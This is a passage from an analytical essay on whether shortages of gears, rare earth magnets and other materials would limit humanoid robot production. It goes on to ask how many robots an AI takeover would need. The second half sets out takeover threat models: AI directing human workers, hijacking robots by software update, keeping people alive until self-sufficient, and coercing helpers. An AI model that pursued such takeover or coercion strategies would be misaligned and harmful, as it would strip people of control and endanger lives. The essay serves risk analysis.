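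Using ferrite in some joints could greatly reduce demand for NdPr. As an illustration, if makers used it in joints that hold 80% of a robot's magnet material and kept NdFeB in the rest, each robot would need only about 0.18 kg of NdPr. A billion robots a year would then take about twice the 2024 supply instead of 11 times.

Some motors create their magnetic field with an electric current instead of permanent magnets. The current has to keep flowing even when nothing moves. Car motors spend little time holding still under load, but the motors in a robot carrying a box do so constantly, so they would heat up and drain the battery. Alden expects magnet-free motors to help mainly by replacing permanent-magnet motors in cars, which would leave more magnets for robots.

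Even if every electric car switched to magnet-free motors, that would free enough NdPr for about 8 million more robots a year and enough heavy rare earths for 26 million. This would help production reach ten million robots a year but would add little toward a billion.

Iron nitride magnets contain no rare earths and could in theory match NdFeB, but they lose their magnetism too easily, a serious weakness in a hot, heavily loaded joint. Adamas lists iron nitride among the possible alternatives. S&P Global reports that two Japanese companies, Proterial and Aichi Steel, are developing and selling magnets free of rare earths. Relying on a new material for a scale-up that starts before 2030 would be risky, because factories would have to learn to make it by the thousand tonnes.

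Makers could also raise gear ratios, which saves magnet but uses more of the precision gears that are likely to run short first.

Past shortages suggest that buyers adapt. After China restricted rare earth exports in 2010, Japan's government and manufacturers cut the country's rare earth demand to 30% below its 2010 level. SMM expects China's output of industrial robots to grow 15% in 2026 but their magnet use to grow only 9%, because makers are redesigning motors to need less magnet material. In October 2026, *TSMC is seeking chipmaking equipment that doesn't contain Chinese rare-earth magnets* (Tom's Hardware) reported that the company had asked its suppliers for alternative motors. Savings of this size would help at ten million robots a year, but at a billion a year only a wholesale switch to a material like ferrite would matter.

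### Whether expensive minerals would slow growth

Binder argues that minerals would barely slow an automated economy, because mining is only about 1% of its output. If mining became ten times as expensive, making the same goods would cost about 9% more, so each doubling of the economy would take only slightly longer.

Rare earths are also a small part of a robot's price. NdPr oxide cost about $90 per kilogram in the second quarter of 2026, by MP Materials' estimate, so the NdPr in a robot costs about $100. Rare earths are around 40% of a magnet's cost, which suggests about $250 for all the magnets in a robot. Dysprosium adds a little more. If NdPr tripled in price, a $10,000 robot would cost about 2% more and a $30,000 robot less than 1% more. The same increase would raise the cost of a car by 0.1%, according to the IEA, so robots are more exposed than cars, but not by enough to matter.

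If magnet metals cost ten times as much, a robot would cost about $900 more. That is little compared with the value of its work, so robot makers could outbid carmakers and wind turbine companies as long as any metal was for sale. Past price rises did little harm to much less profitable products. For example, sales of electric cars kept growing even though magnet metals cost two to four times as much in early 2022 as in 2019.

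Binder's argument is therefore right about cost. Its weakness, as with gears, is that paying more for a metal doesn't immediately increase its supply. If supply could grow only 30% a year, robot makers could take other users' share until production reached about 90 million robots a year, when none would be left to take. After that, production could grow only as fast as mine output rose or designers reduced the rare earths in each robot.

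To supply a billion robots a year, NdPr output would have to double every 17 months for five years. Binder thinks a fully automated American economy could double in 14 months, so mining robots might eventually keep up. In the first years, though, people would still be running the mines, and Binder calculates that large, capital-heavy industries such as electricity would take over four years to double. Rare earths are unlikely to keep worldwide production below ten million robots a year, but they would probably delay reaching a billion a year by several years unless makers switched most joints to ferrite magnets.

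### Copper and lithium

A humanoid contains 4 to 8 kg of copper, according to Nikolic, mostly in its motors and wiring. Ten million robots a year would need 40,000 to 80,000 tonnes, which is negligible. A billion a year would need 4 to 8 million tonnes, about as much as the total growth in copper demand the IEA expects between now and 2040. The IEA already expects mines to fall about 25% short of the copper the world will need in 2035, though its earlier forecast was a 30% shortfall.

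Estimates of the copper in a very large fleet vary widely. Adamas calculates that 10 billion robots would use four years of world output, while S&P Global estimates 16.5 million tonnes, or only 1.65 kg per robot. Either way, the copper in the robots may matter less than the copper in the power lines, factories and data centres that a fast build-out would also need.

Lithium is less of a worry. Adamas estimates that 10 billion robots with 2.3 kilowatt-hour batteries would use 14 times the world's annual lithium supply, so a billion would use about 1.4 times. The tenfold figure that Todd repeated may be a garbled version of a calculation like this one. Nandi reports that a million robots a year would raise lithium demand by a few per cent. By Adamas's figures, they would use about 0.14% of world supply, so the two estimates agree only if Nandi's comparison is with American use.

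Demand could be higher if operators kept spare batteries for each robot so it could work around the clock. Robots that stay in one place could run from a cable and need no battery.

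## How many robots an AI takeover would need

Shortages of gears and magnets would probably keep makers from producing a billion robots a year until well into the 2030s. Whether that would hold back an AI takeover depends on what AI systems would need robots for. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports a definition of takeover that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, gave in a Toronto lecture in November 2026. He defines a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursue their own goals and run the world, and anyone who tried to stop them would be as powerless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military.

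That definition doesn't require robots. AI systems could hold power while people kept doing the physical work, or they could win by force with drones, vehicles and other machines that already exist. They would clearly need a large fleet only if they had to carry on without people. The essay *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* similarly argues that an AI could rule without robots by subjugating people, and that it could even kill everyone without them but would destroy itself as well.

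### Holding power while people do the physical work

In the Asterisk debate, Lee accepted that an AI could in theory run a whole society by having people wear cameras and earpieces and telling them exactly what to do. He thinks this could become possible a decade or more before robots can do everything people do at a reasonable cost, though he doubts that people would put up with it. Cotra wrote in a January 2026 essay that AI systems could plausibly take over the world and keep firm control while still relying on people for important physical tasks.

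AI has already begun to direct people in small ways. Kaufman (2026), in *Teleoperated Humans*, compares this to satellite navigation, where the software plans the route and the driver handles the car. He thinks most people could do most of an electrician's work with an expert looking over their shoulder, since apprentices learn that way. He expects AI to direct workers first in jobs that need no licence, such as repairing air conditioners, and in surgery last. His own example is weaker evidence for physical work, because he followed an AI's instructions to get an app into Apple's Mac store and did nearly all of it on a computer.

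AI systems that took power would have the existing workforce of experienced workers, including the electricians, miners and chip engineers whose skills robots lack. Limits on robot production would therefore not delay a takeover that relied on these workers. The AI systems would depend on people continuing to work, which would give people some power to resist, but that power would shrink as robots replaced them.

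### Winning by force with machines already built

In *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, a paper from the research organisation RAND, Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) warn that a single software update might be enough to put millions of robots already in use under a hostile AI's control. They include self-driving cars, drones and household and business robots in this group. The attacker could be a criminal group, a foreign state or an AI acting on its own. They point out that robots of all types far outnumber the civilian and military staff of the US government.

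The number of robots alone is a poor measure of the danger, because most of them can do very little. Many are vacuum cleaners, and the RAND researchers note that a hacked vacuum cleaner can do much less harm than a hacked humanoid. They worry most about robots that combine mobility, skilful hands and enough onboard computing to run a very capable AI. Few such robots exist today, but they would become common if makers produced 5 to 10 million humanoids a year. The growth in production that makes robots useful would therefore also increase this risk.

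The safeguards RAND proposes would limit what an attacker could gain from each robot. Makers would give a robot only the abilities its job requires, cap its speed and strength where possible, and install software updates only while it was plugged in at an authorised station. Authorised people would have a secure way to shut it down. Governments might ban the most dangerous combinations of abilities in civilian robots. But a general-purpose robot is valuable because it combines these abilities, and the researchers concede that almost any broad restriction would have an economic cost. Restrictions would also be hard to enforce because there would be so many robots to inspect. RAND's paper does not estimate how likely an attack is.

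AI systems might not need to hijack robots if armed forces already relied on AI. Steckler (2026), in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, quotes Cotra's suggestion that governments and militaries could come to depend fully on AI systems, which could then seize power by force. Steckler thinks this is much harder than many people in AI safety believe, and would rather they worked on the risks of poorly controlled AI in military use today. In either view, the risk depends mainly on how much control armed forces give to AI and how well they can take it back, and hardly at all on the supply of reducers.

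### Surviving without people

Cotra defines self-sufficient AI as a set of AI systems and supporting chips, power plants, mines, factories and robots that could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died.

She explains that just to stay switched on, the AI systems would have to repair and eventually replace everything that kept their chips running. They could grow at first by making their software more efficient and fitting more copies onto the same hardware. Eventually they would need to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, make the wafers into chips, and build new data centres and power stations. Over longer periods they would have to find substitutes for scarce materials and cope with pollution from their own industry.

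An AI that killed everyone before it had enough robots to replace human workers would eventually stop running, because power stations need fuel and repairs, and chips and robots wear out. An AI that wanted to last would therefore have a strong reason to keep people alive until it could do without them. This might not protect people from an AI that did not care about its own future or that overestimated what its robots could do.

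In the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Cotra describes three levels of automation for any industry. At "adequacy", machines can produce something without people, however slowly. Farming has not reached it, because tractors and harvesters would stand idle if nobody operated them. At "parity", removing the machines would slow the industry more than removing the people. At "supremacy", the industry would produce more without people. Barely self-sufficient AI corresponds to adequacy across all the industries that make and power AI. She thinks that if those industries reached supremacy, every country would depend on an automated military and AI systems could easily take over.

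### When AI could do without people

In January 2026, Cotra forecast that self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years, and she thinks it could arrive within five. Lee's median estimate is 50 years. He puts the chance at under 10% within 20 years and gives a 10 to 20% chance that it never happens. One reason it might never happen, he argues, is that human bodies may have advantages that steel and plastic can't match, such as fingers that heal after a cut. He compares this with aircraft, which outdo birds in many ways but can't land on a branch.

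Cotra said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that she expects AI to do any work that can be done from a computer better than the best human experts, probably in the early 2030s. She expects those systems to use human labour to build robots, and within perhaps a year or two the robots could be running chip factories, doing the repairs and gathering raw materials. She thinks regulation and slow adoption would add at most a couple of years, because the AI industry sells mostly to other businesses, likes new technology, and could buy up suppliers that were slow to automate.

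AI researcher Ege Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040 (Patel 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). This falls between Cotra's and Lee's dates, although he was forecasting something slightly different. He expects robots to do simple tasks such as folding laundry at roughly human speed in 2027.

Cotra also thinks a takeover might not need conventional robots, because very capable AI could direct laboratory research that led to tiny, partly biological machines able to copy themselves. Such machines would make limits on gears and magnets irrelevant. Lee agrees that a smart enough AI would probably find a way, but thinks it could take decades. Nobody has built such a machine, so there are no production data to test either view.

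### How many people or robots it takes

Cotra guesses that keeping today's AI systems running takes tens of millions of people, and Lee thinks an AI-run society would also need tens of millions of workers. Cotra suggests that millions of robots might need only thousands of people to handle the remaining odd jobs, but Lee thinks the number would stay much higher because those jobs are scattered around the world.

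The number matters to Cotra because it affects how much people are protected by being useful to AI systems. AI systems that needed a million human workers would need cooperation on a large scale, but if they needed only a few thousand, coerced or willing helpers could be enough. She would like someone to map the whole chain of industries behind AI and track how the number changes each year. Even a need for tens of millions of workers would protect only a small part of humanity, since 30 million people is less than 0.4% of the world's population. Feeding, housing and treating those workers would take many more people, but probably not all eight billion.

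The number of robots needed to replace a given number of workers depends on how many hours the robots run and how fast they work. Suppose AI systems need the labor of 30 million people working 40 hours a week, or 1.2 billion hours a week. A robot that runs 150 hours a week at human speed does the work of almost four people, so 8 million robots would be enough. If the robots run only 56 hours a week at half human speed, it would take 43 million. A fleet of 30 million is therefore a reasonable central case.

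One million general-purpose robots might be enough if specialised machines did most of the work. AI systems might need a billion if they had to keep most of the world economy running. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, pointed out that the industries that support AI are hard to separate from the rest of the economy. But AI systems would probably need fewer than a billion robots just to survive, because much of the present economy feeds, houses and entertains people.

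Reliability also matters less if the AI needs fewer robots. Lee said that if a thousand humanoids were enough, they could break down every week and the AI could keep repairing or replacing them. With tens of millions, weekly breakdowns would require a huge repair industry, which would need more robots.

### Knowledge that nobody has written down

Having enough robots would not suffice if the AI systems lacked the know-how to use them. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the factories. His reason is that thousands of specialists in Taiwan know things such as which settings stop a particular machine from failing. People learn this tacit knowledge on the job and often never write it down.

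Cotra answers that companies would already have trained AI on this knowledge, because automating the specialists' work would be profitable. Cotra also suggests that AI might become so good at learning that it could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

Lee doubted that automating chip factories would be especially profitable, since most routine tasks there are already automated and the savings on wages would be modest. Cotra replied that AI companies want more chips than the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC can supply, so the profit would come from building more factories. Lee agreed that new factories would be profitable but suspected that the main obstacle was the difficulty of moving expertise out of Taiwan. If he is right, companies have even more reason to record that expertise and train AI on it, which supports Cotra's case.

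Cotra's case is weaker for obscure suppliers. A company has much less reason to capture the knowledge of a small firm that makes one seal or chemical, yet a chip factory may stop without that product. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to pick up these tasks because they would learn from a very wide range of work, as language models did.

In Lee's thought experiment, everyone who knows the work is lost suddenly. AI systems that ruled while people were still working could watch the specialists and ask them questions for years. Tacit knowledge would therefore hinder AI more if it lost its human workers suddenly than if it replaced them gradually.

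### Rebuilding industry from a few robots

Some people think a few robots, or even one, could be enough. The first robot would salvage parts from the abandoned economy to build a second, and the two would build more. Rooftop solar panels typically last 25 to 30 years, and data centres, cars and warehouses contain plenty of usable equipment. Modern supply chains are complicated partly because companies seek the lowest cost at large scale, so machines with no competitors could use slower, simpler methods.

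Magnets salvaged from existing industrial robots could supply the rare earths for a fleet large enough for self-sufficiency, without any new mining. If the world's 5 million industrial robots each contain 20 kg of magnet, the figure SMM uses for new Chinese arms, they hold about 100,000 tonnes, enough for about 30 million humanoids.

Time and precision are greater problems. Growing from one robot to 30 million takes about 25 doublings. At one doubling a year, that is about as long as the solar panels would normally last. Starting with a thousand robots takes 15 doublings, or 15 years at that pace and seven and a half if each doubling takes six months. The AI systems would have to keep their chips and power running the whole time, replacing failed chips with salvaged ones until the robots had built a chip factory, the most demanding part of the production chain.

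For the fleet to grow, each of the first robots would also have to build, on average, more than one working successor before it broke, which might be within three years. Robots assembled from scrap would probably be less precise than the originals, and so worse at building more robots. The student-built robot that folded laundry used parts from existing suppliers, so it isn't evidence that robots could make those parts. With so few machines, one fire or flood could end the attempt.

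These objections are much weaker if the starting fleet is large. Growing from one million robots to 30 million takes only about five doublings. An AI that could wait would have good reason to let the commercial robot industry grow first, because each doubling before it lost its human workers would make survival easier.

### What production limits would delay

The table shows what fleets of the three sizes would contain if each robot had 3.25 kg of magnet, six planetary reducers and a three-year life. The magnet figure is the middle of the range in Alden's *the robot boom has a magnet problem*.

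| Fleet | Magnet (tonnes) | NdPr compared with 2024 supply | Planetary reducers, in years of present output | Robots a year to replace worn-out ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 3,250 | 1% | 2 | 330,000 |
| 30 million | 97,500 | 32% | 60 | 10 million |
| 1 billion | 3.25 million | 11 times | 2,000 | 330 million |

The last column matters most for self-sufficiency. AI systems that relied on 30 million robots would have to run factories making 10 million a year just to keep the fleet from shrinking. Robots that lasted twice as long would halve that number.

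A second calculation estimates how long each fleet would take to build after robots became able to do most manual work. For factories and gears, it follows Denain and Rivière's example, in which production rises from 200,000 a year to 10 million in three years, and then assumes that production doubles every 6 to 16 months. For magnets, it supposes that other users keep buying as much NdPr as they did in 2024 and robot makers get only the growth in supply. If supply grows at a rate g, then after t years the metal is enough for

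R = 95 million × ((1 + g)^t − 1)

robots a year. Adding up R over the previous three years gives the size of the fleet, if nobody recycles old robots.

| Fleet | Years needed for factories and gears | Years needed for NdPr if supply grows 30% a year | 15% a year | 7% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1.5 to 2 | under 0.5 | under 0.5 | about 0.5 |
| 30 million | 4 to 5 | 1.5 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 billion | 6.5 to 11 | 7 | 12 | 23 |

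Rare earths would not delay a fleet of 1 million or 30 million robots, even if supply grew only 7% a year, about the pace of the past decade. Factories and gears would take longer in both cases.

Rare earth supply could delay a fleet of a billion robots. If supply grew 30% a year, the shortage would add about a year to the fastest factory schedule and nothing to the slowest. The delay would be one to six years at 15% growth and 12 to 17 years at 7%. The longest delays are unlikely, because makers would recycle worn-out robots and redesign motors. At 7% growth, the fleet would take 23 years to build. Perfect recycling would cut that to about 15 years, and using ferrite magnets in the joints that hold 80% of a robot's magnet material would cut it to about nine.

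Gears could delay the middle-sized fleet. The factory schedule needs about twenty times today's output of planetary reducers within three years. If output only quadrupled by the end of 2030 and then doubled every two years, a fleet of 30 million would take about nine years instead of four or five. Designs that use fewer precision gears would reduce the delay.

Given these times, Cotra's forecast of early 2036 could still be right if 30 million robots are enough and robots can do most manual work by about 2031. If a billion are necessary, robots would have to be able to do that work by mid-2029. Her expectation that AI could close the loop in a year or two also depends on the starting fleet. Going from 1 million to 30 million robots in two years means doubling the fleet every five months, about as fast as American synthetic rubber production grew in the Second World War.

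Ordinary sales could provide much of the fleet. Bank of America forecasts 10 million shipments in 2035. If shipments kept growing at the forecast's rate, about 30 million robots would be working by the end of 2036. Adamas Intelligence expects production to accelerate from 2029 and reach tens of millions a year by 2040, with military uses starting in the early 2030s. Lee and Cotra disagree most about whether these robots would be good enough to keep an economy running, and a larger supply of magnets would not resolve that question.

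### Warnings of a takeover within three years

Christiano told a Toronto audience that the risk of an AI takeover within three years is high. He thinks the chance is about 50% if companies develop AI as fast as they can. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he put the risk over the next year closer to 10% than to 1%, and higher if developers take no precautions that slow them down. He also gave about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year unless development slows. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he was speaking as a private citizen.

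These are personal judgements, and other forecasters differ. Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%.

If humanoid production doubled every 6 to 12 months from today's 64,000 a year, the fleet would reach 650,000 to 2.9 million by late 2029, including robots sold as entertainers and teaching aids. That is well short of the 8 to 43 million robots that might replace 30 million workers.

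The gear shortage does little to weaken Christiano's warning. *Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026) summarises his scenario as relying on billions of copies of superhuman AI and existing computer infrastructure, so it doesn't require a new robot fleet. Christiano also thinks that many people would be reasonably likely to die during a takeover, or soon afterwards if the world became hard to live in, and a gear shortage would not prevent those deaths.

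A shortage of robots would make it much harder for AI systems to survive if everyone died. If they took power in late 2029 with a million robots, and the fleet doubled every 6 to 12 months, it would reach 30 million between 2032 and 2034. Until then, the AI systems would need people to run power stations, mines and chip factories. They could need people for much longer if the robots turned out to be unreliable or hard to repair.

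In his interview with Rodriguez, Kokotajlo described an AI takeover followed by human extinction as the default outcome, because AI systems could pursue their goals better without people. On that view, limits on robot production would delay extinction by a few years, which people would spend under AI control. Workers might win back some power by refusing to work, but only if enough of them could agree to do so. AI systems that controlled communications and supplies could make that very difficult.
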